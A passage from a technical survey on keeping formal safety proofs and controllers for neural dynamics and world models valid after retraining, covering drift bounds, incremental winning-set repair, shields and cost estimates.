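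The theorem guarantees safety on the old task, but it does not guarantee that the region contains a policy that performs well on either task. It also assumes a finite list of states. Anisimov and colleagues leave infinite and continuous state spaces to future work, as well as how the size of the region depends on the network. For a dynamics model, cells could replace the listed states, since there are finitely many cells and bound propagation covers every state in each one.

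### The tightest cell sets the limit

For each cell q and input u, let W(q, u) be the set of weights for which the model sends every state in q under u to a recorded successor cell. By the definition of soundness, the whole abstraction is sound for new weights exactly when they lie in the intersection of all the sets W(q, u).

In the four-cell example with only b changing, we can compute the sets exactly:

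| Cell | Successors | Values of b for which the list is sound |
|---|---|---|
| q₁ | q₁, q₂ | 0 to 0.375 |
| q₂ | q₂ | 0.125 to 0.25 |
| q₃ | q₂, q₃ | 0 to 0.45 |
| q₄ | q₃ | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| All four | | 0.2 to 0.25 |

Three of the four cells would allow b to rise to 0.375 or more, but q₂ limits it to 0.25. q₄ sets the lower limit. A box centred on 0.22, like the symmetric boxes in SafeAdapt, could extend only 0.02 in each direction and would exclude the harmless update to 0.245. The boxes of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues can be asymmetric, so they could cover the whole range.

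This limit becomes severe in a large abstraction. The cart-and-pole graph has 384,000 pairs of cell and input, and each enclosure has eight faces. If the gaps between faces and grid lines are spread evenly between zero and one cell width, as in the earlier estimate, the smallest of these three million gaps would be about a three-millionth of a cell width. The region in which every successor list stays sound would then be almost a single point. (This is a rough calculation, not a published result.)

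The simplest remedy is to choose the weight intervals first and then add the arrows they require, which affects only the tight cells. By the same estimate, intervals that let outputs move by 1% of a cell width would add arrows to about 8% of the pairs. Proving a weaker property can also allow wider intervals. For example, if the graph only has to show that states below 0.5 stay there, q₃ and q₄ no longer matter, and b can be anything from 0 to 0.25.

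Another remedy is to give each cell its own region and recompute only the cells whose regions the weights have left. Storing a separate box for every pair would take about 209 gigabytes for the cart and pole, but if all the boxes have the same proportions, the program can store only a scale factor for each, which takes 1.5 megabytes. It would choose a standard width for every weight, then find how far it can stretch all the widths together before a given cell gains an arrow. After an update, the program can find the stretch required to cover the new weights in one pass over them, and every cell whose limit is at least that large keeps its list. Like the calculation above, this method is a derivation that nobody appears to have tested.

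The scale factors have to cover every update of a given size, so they are more conservative than a drift bound for one known update. They are most useful when the model changes too often for a program to compute new drift bounds each time.

### Is there enough room to learn?

Constrained training can fail because the region may not contain any weights that fit the new data. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that interval bounds become looser as networks get deeper and wider. Uncertainty in an early layer passes through all the later ones, so the weights in early layers may have almost no room to change. The accuracy of 0.20 on the second pair of digits shows that this can happen even in a network with three layers.

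Their larger experiments avoid most of the problem by training only the layers on top of a fixed feature extractor. Wei and Liu's results also support this approach, since interval weights barely reduced coverage when only the last layer changed. For a dynamics model, it would mean freezing the early layers and allowing only the last layer's weights to vary, using the whole permitted range. Whether the last layer could then correct the model's errors would depend on the features the frozen layers produce.

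SafeAdapt's results are more encouraging, but its tasks are easier to reconcile than old and new versions of a dynamics model. In Frozen Lake, the network's input includes a label for the current task, and in the apple environment it shows where the apples are, so the network can respond differently on the new task without changing its response on the old one. The image and text experiments also add new inputs, but these don't always identify the task.

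Engineers often retrain a dynamics model because its predictions were wrong for states that the abstraction already covers. Retraining must then change the model's outputs for those states, but the old successor lists restrict these outputs. A small correction may still fit if the new output stays within the recorded successors. If the correct next state lies in a cell missing from the successor list, no weights in the region can predict it.

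Suppose the floor under a robot has changed, and the four-cell model now needs b = 0.26 to match the real system. Constrained training would stop with b just below 0.25. The graph would still correctly prove that the model's states below 0.5 stay there, but some of the robot's would not. The engineer should therefore re-estimate the allowance for model error after constrained training, as after any other update. If the error stays high while many weights are stuck at their limits, the constraint is probably preventing the model from learning the change, and the engineer should lift it and rebuild the affected cells.

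## If some transitions change, how much of the safety proof or controller can be kept?

If an update only removes transitions, the old winning set and its controller still work, although a larger winning set may now exist. New transitions can make the winning set smaller. For a safety specification, a program can find the new set by shrinking the old one. If the specification is to reach a goal, shrinking the old set can give a false result, and the program needs a stored distance from each cell to the goal. Retraining usually adds some transitions and removes others, so the program should process the additions first.

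### Shrinking and growing

For a safety specification, the program finds the winning set by the repeated elimination described in the first section, which keeps only cells with an input whose recorded successors are all still in the set. To find the cells that can reach a goal, the program starts with the goal cells and repeatedly adds any cell with an input whose recorded successors are all already in the set, until a round adds no cells.

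*Lazy Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis* (Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues, 2018) describes both computations and lets a controller offer several inputs in the same cell. After an update, the controller can then drop an input that has become unsafe and keep the others. For example, the four-cell model f(x) = 0.5x + b − 0.3·ReLU(x − 0.5) could have a brake that lowers b by 0.04. If retraining raises b from 0.22 to 0.26, q₂ gains a transition to q₃ only when the brake is off. To stay below 0.5, the controller drops the unbraked input in q₂, and the winning set is still {q₁, q₂}.

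To eliminate cells without searching the whole graph again, the program can store a count, for each pair of cell and input, of the successors outside the winning set. When it eliminates a cell, it adds one to the count of every pair with a transition into that cell. It eliminates a cell once every input for that cell has a count above zero. The amount of work then depends mainly on the number of transitions into the eliminated cells.

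### The four cases

With the cells and inputs fixed, an extra arrow can only make a specification harder to guarantee, and removing one can only make it easier. The definitions then give four cases:

| Specification | Arrows only added | Arrows only removed |
|---|---|---|
| Stay safe | The old set may be too large. Shrinking it gives the exact new set. | The old set and controller still work, but a larger set may exist. |
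| Reach a goal | The old set may be too large, and neither shrinking nor growing it is reliable. | The old set and controller still work. Growing the set gives the exact new one. |

For safety, shrinking the old winning set gives the new one, because the new set lies inside the old one and elimination never discards a cell that belongs in the new set.

Checking whether a cell's successors lie in the old winning set does not work when the task is to reach a goal. Consider the four-cell model without the brake, with q₂ as the goal. At b = 0.26, the only arrow from q₁ leads to q₂, so the winning set is {q₁, q₂}. If retraining lowers b to 0.1, the range of q₁ becomes [0.1, 0.225], so a state in q₁ stays there forever and settles at 0.2. The cell q₁ still passes the check because its only successor, q₁ itself, is in the old set, which makes the reasoning circular.

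The program can avoid this by storing, for each cell, the number of steps within which the controller can guarantee reaching the goal. At b = 0.26, this count is 0 for q₂ and 1 for q₁. New arrows can only raise the counts, so the program can start from the old ones. After the update, q₁'s count must be at least one more than itself, so it keeps rising. With four cells, no guaranteed route takes more than three steps, so the program drops q₁ when its count passes 3.

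### When an update adds and removes arrows

The following procedure, derived from the four cases, handles a safety specification after retraining:

1. Add every new arrow and keep the obsolete ones.
2. Shrink the old winning set. The controller for the remaining cells is valid for the new model and can be used immediately.
3. Delete the obsolete arrows.
4. Put back the safe cells outside the winning set that have lost an arrow, along with any others that can reach them through safe cells outside the set. Then shrink again.

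Step 4 finds the largest winning set because any cell it doesn't put back has the same options as before and would fail again. If the specification requires reaching a goal, the program raises the step counts in step 2 and grows the set in step 4.

If the system is running, the program should add the new transitions before it deletes the obsolete ones and enlarges the winning set. Otherwise, the set could temporarily include cells that the new transitions make unsafe.

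The update from b = 0.22 to b = 0.26 makes the specification "stay below 0.5" false, so the proof cannot be saved. The program eliminates both states in the old winning set {q₁, q₂}. In step 2, it eliminates q₂ because of its new arrow to q₃, and then q₁ because of its arrow to q₂. Step 3 deletes the arrows from q₁ to itself and from q₃ to q₂. Step 4 puts q₁ back because it lost an arrow, but the program eliminates it again because its remaining arrow leads to q₂.

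The same update makes it possible to prove the opposite specification, "stay above 0.5". At b = 0.22, its winning set was empty because q₃ had an arrow to q₂ and q₄ had one to q₃. Step 4 puts back q₃, which has lost its arrow to q₂, and q₄, which leads to q₃. Both stay in the set because all their remaining arrows lead to q₃. A program that only added cells whose successors were already in the winning set would add nothing, because the set starts empty.

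### Incremental game solving and why it depends on a fixed system

Sağlam and colleagues use a more elaborate version of the step counts. Their specification requires the system to return to a goal infinitely often, with probability one. They learn the unknown dynamics f from recorded moves. Suppose input u took the system from state xᵢ to xᵢ⁺, the noise lies between l and h, and f changes by at most L per unit change in the state. In one dimension, every state x then satisfies

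xᵢ⁺ − L·|xᵢ − x| − h ≤ f(x, u) ≤ xᵢ⁺ + L·|xᵢ − x| − l.

Suppose L = 0.5 and the noise lies within ±0.01. A recorded move from 0.4 to 0.42 puts f(0.5) between 0.36 and 0.48. Another from 0.48 to 0.465 puts it between 0.445 and 0.485. Together they put it between 0.445 and 0.48, and more data can only narrow this range. As data is added, the graph therefore loses possible moves and gains moves that are certain, and both changes help the controller.

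The algorithm treats the graph as a game in which the environment tries to keep the controller from its goal. Each node's rank is roughly how many more times the environment may have to let the controller reach the goal before it can block the goal for good. If the rank passes a fixed maximum, the controller wins from that node. New data can only weaken the environment, so ranks never fall, and the algorithm can start from the old ranks and raise only those that are now too low.

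Computing the first set of ranks this way is slow because the algorithm may have to raise a node's rank as many times as there are cells and goal cells combined. Sağlam and colleagues therefore solve the first game with a faster method, which they prove gives the same ranks.

In a simulation of a robot moving in two dimensions, with new data arriving from five rooms in turn, the algorithm took between 12 and 19 seconds per room to update the winning set. Solving the game again took between 79 and 173 seconds per room. Updating took 73 seconds in total, compared with 709 for solving again, and both methods found the same winning sets. Each batch of data changed only one part of the graph, which favours incremental solving, whereas retraining may change arrows everywhere.

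The algorithm also can't be used unchanged after retraining, because it never lowers a rank. For example, a simpler rank for "stay below 0.5" is the number of steps in which the environment can force the state from a given cell to 0.5 or above. This rank is infinite for q₁ and q₂ at b = 0.22, but at b = 0.26 it is 2 for q₁ and 1 for q₂. An algorithm that starts from the old ranks and can only raise them would leave both at infinity and wrongly report that the cells are safe.

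The bounds from old data also fail because they describe a different function. The lifting algorithm could still help in step 4, when the program only deletes arrows, but the program would first have to lower every rank affected by the arrows added in step 1.

### Local repair for a changed disturbance

Bai and colleagues handle both added and removed transitions, but for a system whose equations stay fixed and whose disturbance limit changes in a known region. Their program recomputes the transitions from cells in and next to that region. If a trajectory from one of these cells may enter the region, the program also checks that cell's neighbours, and so on outwards. This catches trajectories that enter and leave the region within one time step. They prove that the repaired graph is identical to one built from scratch.

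| System | Cells | Inputs | Share of the state space changed | Full rebuild | Local repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, 12 dimensions | 1,259,712 | 625 | 12.5% | 815 s | 235 s |
| Vehicle, 5 dimensions | 195,657 | 49 | 9% | 34 s | 8 s |

Another version recomputes a fixed area around the changed region, which is easier to run in parallel. It took 155 seconds for the quadrotor, but for the vehicle it recomputed the whole state space and saved nothing.

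Bai and colleagues still compute the winning set and controller from scratch after each repair. This takes only 17 seconds for the quadrotor and 2 for the vehicle, so incremental solving would save little time in these examples.

A program could apply the same kind of repair after retraining by treating the output drift as an extra disturbance. But the drift is usually nonzero everywhere, so the changed region could be the whole state space. The program would still need the margin test to narrow down which cells need repair.

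Bai and colleagues leave open what to do if the system is in a cell that drops out of the winning set. In the four-cell model without a brake, suppose the state is 0.45 when b changes to 0.26. The next two states are 0.485 and 0.5025, and no controller can prevent this. After step 2, the program should therefore check that the current state is still in the winning set before switching to the new controller.

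### When old probability bounds stay valid

Reuse could save more time in models with noise, where solving can take longer than building the abstraction, as it did in the cart-and-pole experiment by Mathiesen and colleagues.

If the specification covers a fixed number of steps, we can adjust the old guarantee without solving anything. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate, as in the stretched coordinates of Adams and colleagues. Let d be the largest straight-line distance between the old and new models' predictions. Then the distributions of the next state under the two models differ by at most 0.4d in the probability of any event. Over N steps, the old controller's probability of success therefore falls by at most

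0.4·N·d.

This follows from a standard argument about random processes and is not a published result about abstractions. If each of four coordinates drifts by 1% of the standard deviation, d is 0.02. A guarantee of 0.9 then falls to 0.82 at worst over ten steps, and the bound is useless over 1,000 steps.

To get tighter guarantees, the program must rerun value iteration. Each round replaces every cell's value with the worst-case average of its successors' values under the best input. If the specification has no time limit, starting from the old values may save many rounds, but the result is not always sound. The conditions below follow from the definitions.

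The program can check the old upper bounds on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe cell by running one round of updates with the new probability ranges. If no value rises, all the old bounds are valid for the new model. If some values rise, the program can increase those bounds and check again.

A lower bound on the probability of reaching a goal needs more care. Starting the iteration from the old values is sound if none of them is above its true new value. This holds if every probability range has only become narrower, but retraining rarely guarantees that. If a cell had an old value of 0.9 and the new model always stays in that cell, its value remains 0.9 in every round, although the true probability is now zero. Starting all values from zero avoids this problem.

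If the specification has a fixed number of steps, the program works backwards from the last step. It can reuse a cell's value at a given step only if the cell's ranges and its successors' values at the following step have not changed.

Kwiatkowska, Parker and Qu, in *Incremental Quantitative Verification for Markov Decision Processes*, avoid solving the whole model again by dividing it into groups of states that can all reach one another. When some probabilities change, the change can affect only the groups that contain them and the groups that lead into those. The program skips a group if its own probabilities and its successors' values haven't changed. They also prove that if the successors' values change by less than ε, the group's values also change by less than ε, so the program can skip the group with only a small error.

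In tests that changed the probabilities at three random states, this was up to 50 times faster than solving the model again. For a network protocol with 2.3 million states, the time fell from 191 seconds to 24.

This method requires every transition with probability zero to stay at zero after the dynamics model is retrained. With Gaussian noise, almost every cell can transition to every other, so most of the graph may form a single group, leaving little to skip. Its value iteration also stops when the values have nearly settled, so the result is an approximation, and a proven upper bound on danger would still need the one-round check.

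In later work, Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues apply incremental verification to systems that use the results to adjust themselves while running. They use policy iteration, which repeatedly evaluates a controller and improves it. The old controller is a sensible starting point because its exact probability of success on the new model is a lower bound on the highest probability any controller can achieve.

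Another approach is to build a formula for the result once and evaluate it whenever the probabilities change. Kwiatkowska, Parker and colleagues mention this approach in *On Incremental Quantitative Verification for Probabilistic Systems*. It applies to models without control inputs. For an abstraction with thousands of cells, each with its own probabilities, the formula would probably be far too large.

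### Keeping the system safe during the repair

If the old graph correctly allows for model error and the real system hasn't changed, the old controller can keep running. If the system has changed, the program needs a temporary controller until it has computed new enclosures.

The quickest sound option is to assume that every flagged pair of cell and input can lead anywhere, and then shrink the winning set. This is an application of step 2, not a published method. As each new enclosure is computed, the program deletes the transitions it rules out and returns cells to the winning set where possible. In the four-cell example with a drift bound of 0.025, only q₄ is flagged, so {q₁, q₂} is still winning for "stay below 0.5". But if many cells are flagged and have no other safe input, the winning set may be empty.

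Engineers can also prepare before the update by widening every enclosure by a robustness margin. The controller then works for any number of unexpected moves, provided that no prediction moves further than the margin. However, Samuel, Mallik and colleagues (2020), in *Resilient Abstraction-Based Controller Design*, point out that a wide margin can make the task impossible. Their example is a robot that carries coffee through an office where someone may have spilled water. If the controller must be designed as if the whole floor were always wet, there may be no safe route.

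They instead build the graph twice, once for normal disturbances and once for large ones. Arrows that appear only with large disturbances become disturbance arrows. The controller must meet the specification when the system follows normal arrows, and should tolerate as many disturbance arrows as possible. A cell has resilience k if the controller can still succeed from it after up to k − 1 disturbances. From some cells, the controller can tolerate any finite number of disturbances, and from others it can tolerate infinitely many.

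The method builds on Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann's *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (2017), which explains why the usual game against the environment doesn't suit rare disturbances. If an opponent could cause disturbances at will, it could keep causing them until the controller failed.

In a test by Samuel and colleagues, a wheeled robot could reach its target through a narrow passage or a wide one. The ordinary controller steered it along the shorter route through the narrow passage, while the resilient controller steered it through the wide one. The ordinary controller took 24 minutes to compute, and the resilient one took 49 minutes when the large disturbances were up to 2. When they were up to 0.5, the resilient controller took more than seven hours, because the cells then had 16 levels of resilience instead of 3.

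After retraining, the model repeats an unrecorded move every time the system returns to the same state, so a controller that tolerates only a few such moves may soon fail. Finite resilience can still leave time for a repair. Each step contains at most one unrecorded move, so if the current cell has resilience 16, safety is guaranteed for at least 15 steps, even if every move is unrecorded. This follows from the definition of resilience, provided that every unrecorded move is among the disturbance arrows.

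A shield checks each command from a controller and can replace it before it reaches the system. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) recomputes the shield at regular intervals while the system runs. The method counts how often each state follows another, uses the counts to estimate transition probabilities, and computes a new shield from the updated model. The old shield stays in use until the new one is ready. The paper demonstrates this on traffic lights, where an accident can suddenly send far more cars down side roads.

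Their shield minimises a weighted average of two long-run penalties, one for poor performance and one for overruling the controller, so it does not guarantee that the system will avoid a particular state. Its estimates can also be out of date between updates. A shield that allowed only inputs leading into the winning set would give a firm guarantee for the new model, but only after step 2 had finished.

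## When is reuse cheaper than starting again, and does it reach today's world models?

Reuse takes less computation than a full rebuild when many of the old proofs took a long search and the program can bound the output drift quickly. Dynamics models with a handful of state variables can meet both conditions. Reuse is not yet possible for large world models because their states contain hundreds to hundreds of thousands of numbers, and no known method can build even a first grid over so many. Retraining the network that produces those numbers can also change what every cell means.

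### A cost account

A rebuild computes a new enclosure for every cell, runs branch and bound wherever the enclosure is too loose, and solves for the winning set. Reuse requires a drift bound for every cell but new proofs only for the flagged cells, plus time to load the stored results and repair the winning set.

Let N be the number of cells, c the average time to rebuild one cell, d the time to bound its drift, and p the share of cells that the margin test flags. If solving from scratch takes time G, and loading and repair together take R, then

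rebuild = N·c + G

reuse = N·d + p·N·c + R,

and reuse is faster as long as

p < 1 − d/c + (G − R)/(N·c).

If building takes most of the time, the last term is small, and the break-even share depends mainly on how long it takes to compute a drift bound compared with rebuilding a cell.

Take 100,000 cells, no control input, and these illustrative times:

- A bounding call, which gives a fresh enclosure, takes 1 millisecond.
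- 5% of the cells also need branch and bound, with 100 calls each on average.
- A drift bound takes 0.1 milliseconds if only the last layer changed and the program stored the ranges of the last hidden layer.
- A drift bound takes 3 milliseconds if the program has to pass the cell through both networks and track the difference.
- Solving from scratch takes 10 seconds, and loading and repair take 7.

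The average time to rebuild a cell is 1 + 0.05·100 = 6 milliseconds, so a full rebuild takes 610 seconds. The table assumes that 8% or 57% of cells are flagged. These are the earlier estimates for four dimensions when the drift is 1% or 10% of the cell width, respectively.

| Method | 8% flagged | 57% flagged | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild everything | 610 s | 610 s | – |
| Quick drift bound for every cell | 65 s | 359 s | 98.8% |
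| Two-network drift bound for every cell | 355 s | 649 s | 50.5% |
| Fresh enclosure for every cell, two-network drift bound for the hard 5% only | 162 s | 407 s | 97.6% |

For an easy cell, a fresh enclosure gives the new successors in a third of the time it takes to pass the cell through both networks. The two-network bound saves time only where it can replace a search. The method in the last row therefore starts with fresh enclosures and bounds the drift only where an enclosure touches a cell that the old proof had ruled out. If no cell needed branch and bound, a rebuild would take 110 seconds, while two-network bounds for every cell would take 300 seconds before any repair.

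The table assumes that the test flags hard and easy cells equally often, which is probably too optimistic. A branch-and-bound proof can stop as soon as it succeeds, so the range it proves may fit inside the allowed cells with only a tiny margin. If all 5,000 hard cells failed the test, the last method would take 622 seconds, slightly longer than a rebuild. If replaying the old specification trees halved the number of calls, this would fall to about 372 seconds.

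Build time per pair of cell and input varies widely. The cart-and-pole abstraction took about 0.6 milliseconds per pair. The five-dimensional abstraction of Adams and colleagues took 1.5 hours for about 45,000 pairs in its final version, or 0.12 seconds per pair. That is about 200 times as long, partly because their method also computes ranges for the probabilities of moving between cells and repeats the work as it refines the cells.

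The time spent on solving also limits how much reuse can save. If solving took as long as before, eliminating the time spent computing transitions would speed up the work of Adams and colleagues by at most a factor of four. For the cart and pole, where solving took 551 of 787 seconds, the limit is a factor of 1.4. Wei and Liu report that computing output ranges during repeated splitting took up to 99.4% of the time in their experiments, so reuse could save much more there.

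After each update, a program can run the margin test on 500 randomly chosen cells to help decide whether to reuse the abstraction or rebuild it. This estimates, to within about four percentage points, the share of all cells that the test would flag. Timing the same cells gives c and d.

### Why stored trees bring little on a fine grid

A fine grid already contains many of the splits that a specification tree would record. In the toy network from the first section, the proof for the cell M = [1, 2] needed a split because the second neuron switches on at 1.5. If the grid had a line at 1.5, the neuron would be off throughout [1, 1.5] and on throughout [1.5, 2]. One bounding call would then settle each cell, with no tree to store. If an update moved the switching point to 1.7, the cell [1.5, 2] might need a split, but the old proof would contain none to reuse.

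A rough argument for a network with one hidden layer shows how this changes with cell width. Suppose we halve the width:

1. A neuron is uncertain only in cells where it switches between on and off, so the average cell has about half as many uncertain neurons.
2. The input of each uncertain neuron varies half as much, so the neuron adds about half as much looseness to the enclosure.
3. The total looseness therefore falls to a quarter, while the cells are half as wide.

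Halving the cell width halves the ratio of looseness to cell width, and also halves the share of cells where the looseness adds a false arrow. In four dimensions, the grid then has 16 times as many cells, so the number of these hard cells still grows about eightfold, but each should need fewer splits.

By the earlier estimate, the share of cells that fail the margin test doubles at the same time. After an update, a fine grid therefore has many flagged cells that take one call each. A coarse grid has fewer flagged cells but harder queries, so stored trees should help most there.

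Some standard benchmarks are weighted towards hard queries. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 verifiers on 3,373 queries in the main track. One entry, SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation without any splitting, proved 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for the winner, α,β-CROWN. Some of the gap arises because SuperSimple took part in fewer benchmarks, but several benchmarks also leave out queries that CROWN can prove without splitting. The results are therefore weak evidence about how a verifier would perform on a grid of small cells.

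A single query can cover the whole state space, at the opposite extreme from a fine grid. The competition's cersyve benchmark includes such queries for safety certificates, with two to six state dimensions. Each network combines the certificate with the system's dynamics and controller, and the benchmark provides a pre-trained and a fine-tuned certificate for each control task. These pairs would be a natural test of tree reuse after fine-tuning, although the fine-tuning changes the certificate instead of the dynamics.

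### Changes that defeat reuse

A new architecture makes most stored proofs unusable, because specification trees, weight regions and differential verification all require the old and new networks to have matching architectures. Adding neurons to existing layers is less serious, because padding the old network with zeros gives it the same shape as the new one. But if the new model has an extra state variable, the old cells no longer divide its state space.

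Reuse doesn't help when the weights change a lot, even if the architecture stays the same. If every cell fails the margin test, the program computes the drift bounds and still has to rebuild everything. Replaying old trees can also be slower than starting again, as it was in IVAN's tests with the largest random changes.

Retraining the encoder is more dangerous because the safety claim can become false even when every check on the transitions succeeds. In many world models, the state is a list of numbers, called a code, rather than positions and speeds. An encoder network computes the code from a camera image, and the dynamics part predicts the next code. A cell is then a region of codes, and the encoder determines which real situations belong to it, so retraining the encoder can change what the cell contains.

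Suppose a ball lies on a track one metre long, with a hump in the middle and a pit at the right end. The encoder turns an image of the ball into one number z, equal to the ball's distance from the left end in metres. The dynamics model is

f(z) = z + 0.2·(z − 0.5), cut off at 0 and 1.

Let cell L contain the codes below 0.5 and cell R the rest. The only arrows are from L to L and from R to R. The abstraction proves that a ball starting left of the hump never reaches the pit.

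Now suppose retraining produces a mirrored encoder, so that z is the distance from the right end. A ball at 0.7 metres has code 0.3, and f(0.3) = 0.26 correctly predicts that it rolls to 0.74 metres. The dynamics model is accurate with either encoder, so its weights can stay the same. The output drift is then zero, both cells pass the margin test, and the transition list is still correct. But L now contains the balls to the right of the hump, which roll into the pit.

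Training that rewards only accurate prediction would not favour one of these encoders over the other. Fine-tuning is more likely to shift the codes slightly than to mirror them, but small shifts matter too. If the pit begins at 0.9 metres and every code falls by 0.05, a ball at 0.92 metres gets the code 0.87, which is outside the cells marked as unsafe.

A safety claim about codes therefore needs two more facts. The code of every dangerous situation must lie in a cell marked unsafe, and the code of every possible starting situation must lie in a starting cell. If no code moves by more than 0.05, the program can preserve both by adding every cell within 0.05 of the unsafe cells to the unsafe set, and doing the same for the starting cells. It then has to recompute the winning set. (This follows from the definitions and is not a published method.)

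Such a limit is hard to prove for every image the camera could produce, because nobody has an exact description of that set of images and the encoders are large. *JEPA Dots* (2026) lists two encoders from the V-JEPA 2.1 family of video models, with 87 million and 305 million parameters. Sampled images give only a statistical estimate of how far the codes move.

### How large a model can a verifier handle?

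The difficulty of verifying a network depends on both its parameter count and how much of the input space the proof has to cover. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track queries in VNN-COMP 2026. The largest network had 138 million parameters, but its queries covered only small changes to individual images. The networks whose queries covered a whole state space were tens of thousands of times smaller.

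Current world models are mostly transformers, the architecture behind large language models. The transformers in VNN-COMP's vision benchmark have at most 76,000 parameters. Ladner and colleagues note that the designers of these transformers made them shallow and narrow, and replaced one standard component, because transformers are hard to verify.

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) presents robot world models with up to 8 billion parameters, about 100,000 times as many. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, which learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft by practising inside its own world model. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) describes a much smaller model, with a state of 192 numbers.

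| Network | Parameters | Size of the input or state | What one proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor with neural dynamics (VNN-COMP) | 275 | 6 | part of the state space |
| Safety certificates (VNN-COMP) | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | the whole state space |
| Cart-and-pole dynamics model | 68,000 | 4 | one of 192,000 cells |
| Vision transformers (VNN-COMP) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | small changes to one image |
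| VGG16 image classifier (VNN-COMP) | 138 million | about 150,000 | small changes to one image |
| Small robot world model | not stated | 192 | – |
| Dreamer 4, dynamics part | 1.6 billion | 256 or 512 vectors per frame | – |
| RoboJEPA, dynamics part | 22 million to 8 billion | 499,200 per camera view | – |

The RoboJEPA figure follows from its encoder, which, at the lower of its two resolutions, divides a camera image into 15 × 20 patches and represents each with 1,664 numbers. Splitting each number's range in two would give a cell count with about 150,000 digits. Even for the small model with 192 numbers, the same split would give about 6 × 10⁵⁷ cells.

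The problem is harder still because these models predict from several past frames, so a cell would have to describe a history instead of a single state. Dreamer 4 uses up to 192 frames. It also starts each prediction from random noise and refines it in four passes through the network, so an abstraction would need probabilities, and enclosing one step would mean bounding all four passes. RoboJEPA avoids the randomness because it predicts the next code in one deterministic pass. According to Hafner and colleagues, controllable video models such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3 often need many GPUs just to simulate one scene in real time.

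Recent abstraction research still works with few dimensions. Nazeri and Soudjani (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, build abstractions directly from recorded transitions and test them on benchmarks that include a pendulum, a wheeled robot and a four-dimensional robot model. Their method stores the probability ranges in factored form, which takes up to 23 times less memory than an unfactored abstraction. This makes larger grids practical, but adding one dimension with 20 divisions would cancel nearly all of that reduction if memory grows in proportion to the number of cells.

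### How engineers update world models

Many current designs keep the encoder fixed, which removes the danger of mirrored codes. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a robot world model whose dynamics part is trained on top of a frozen encoder, and RoboJEPA does the same. Dreamer 4 also freezes its encoder while the dynamics part learns. It then fine-tunes the dynamics part to predict actions and rewards as well, and freezes that part while the agent practises. An abstraction of its dynamics, if one existed, would need updating after fine-tuning but not during practice.

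Even a frozen encoder may still be replaced. Zholus and colleagues chose V-JEPA 2.1 because their models improved predictably with size when they used it, but not when they used V-JEPA 2. Anyone who switches encoders has to start the abstraction again. In the small robot model in the table, the encoder and dynamics part are trained together, so each retraining can change the codes.

Continual learning, in which a model keeps learning as new tasks arrive, changes the weights more often. *Before We Adapt* (2026) describes several approaches, which differ in how well they would suit proof reuse:

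- Replay mixes old data into the new training data. It tends to preserve old predictions but sets no limit on the drift.
- Regularization restrains changes to the weights. Smaller changes should let more cells pass the margin test, but a penalty alone guarantees nothing.
- Network expansion adds parameters for new tasks, so the program has to pad the old network or start again.
- Online learning makes many updates in a row. Weight intervals suit it if each update is small.

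*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) mentions a shallow world model that learns online through a series of tasks and uses its predictions to plan. Repeated verification is more realistic for a shallow network than for a large transformer, if the shallow network's state is also small.

Sometimes the world model doesn't need to change. *Before We Adapt* argues that an agent should ideally reuse its world model when its existing knowledge still applies. In *Dream to Remember* (2026), a robot can learn new tasks by adapting only a small module that steers its actions, while its off-the-shelf world model stays frozen. If such a model had a sound abstraction, every transition in the abstraction would remain valid after the robot learned a new task. The program would only have to check that the new actions keep the system in the winning set.

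### The case for reuse, and its limits

For small dynamics models, reuse could make frequent verification practical. In the worked example, checking a small update to the last layer takes about one minute instead of ten, so an engineer could verify the model after every such update instead of once a day. Wei and Liu have already checked their motion predictor this often, but only for a single fixed property. No published study appears to have carried a whole abstraction of a neural dynamics model through retraining, so time savings on that scale are still a projection.

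Rebuilding is also getting faster, so reuse saves less time. Ladner and colleagues report that the best verifiers again combine bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound. A GPU can process many cells at once. Two people wrote the second-placed verifier, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding assistant.

For large world models, building the first abstraction is a bigger obstacle than repeating proofs after an update. According to *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, current algorithms either take a long time to build a small abstraction or quickly build one with a very large number of states. Reuse reduces the time per cell but not the number of cells. With 20 divisions per dimension, even a hundredfold speedup would allow only about one and a half more dimensions in the same time. That speedup would also apply only to updates, not to building the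 first abstraction.

An engineer who needs a large world model for planning could use a separate, small dynamics model for safety. The small model would predict only the few quantities in the safety claim, such as position and speed, and a shield built from its abstraction would check the planner's commands. If sensors measure those quantities directly, retraining the large model or its encoder does not invalidate the shield's proof. The small model's allowance for error would have to cover everything it leaves out, and a large allowance could make the shield block many harmless commands.
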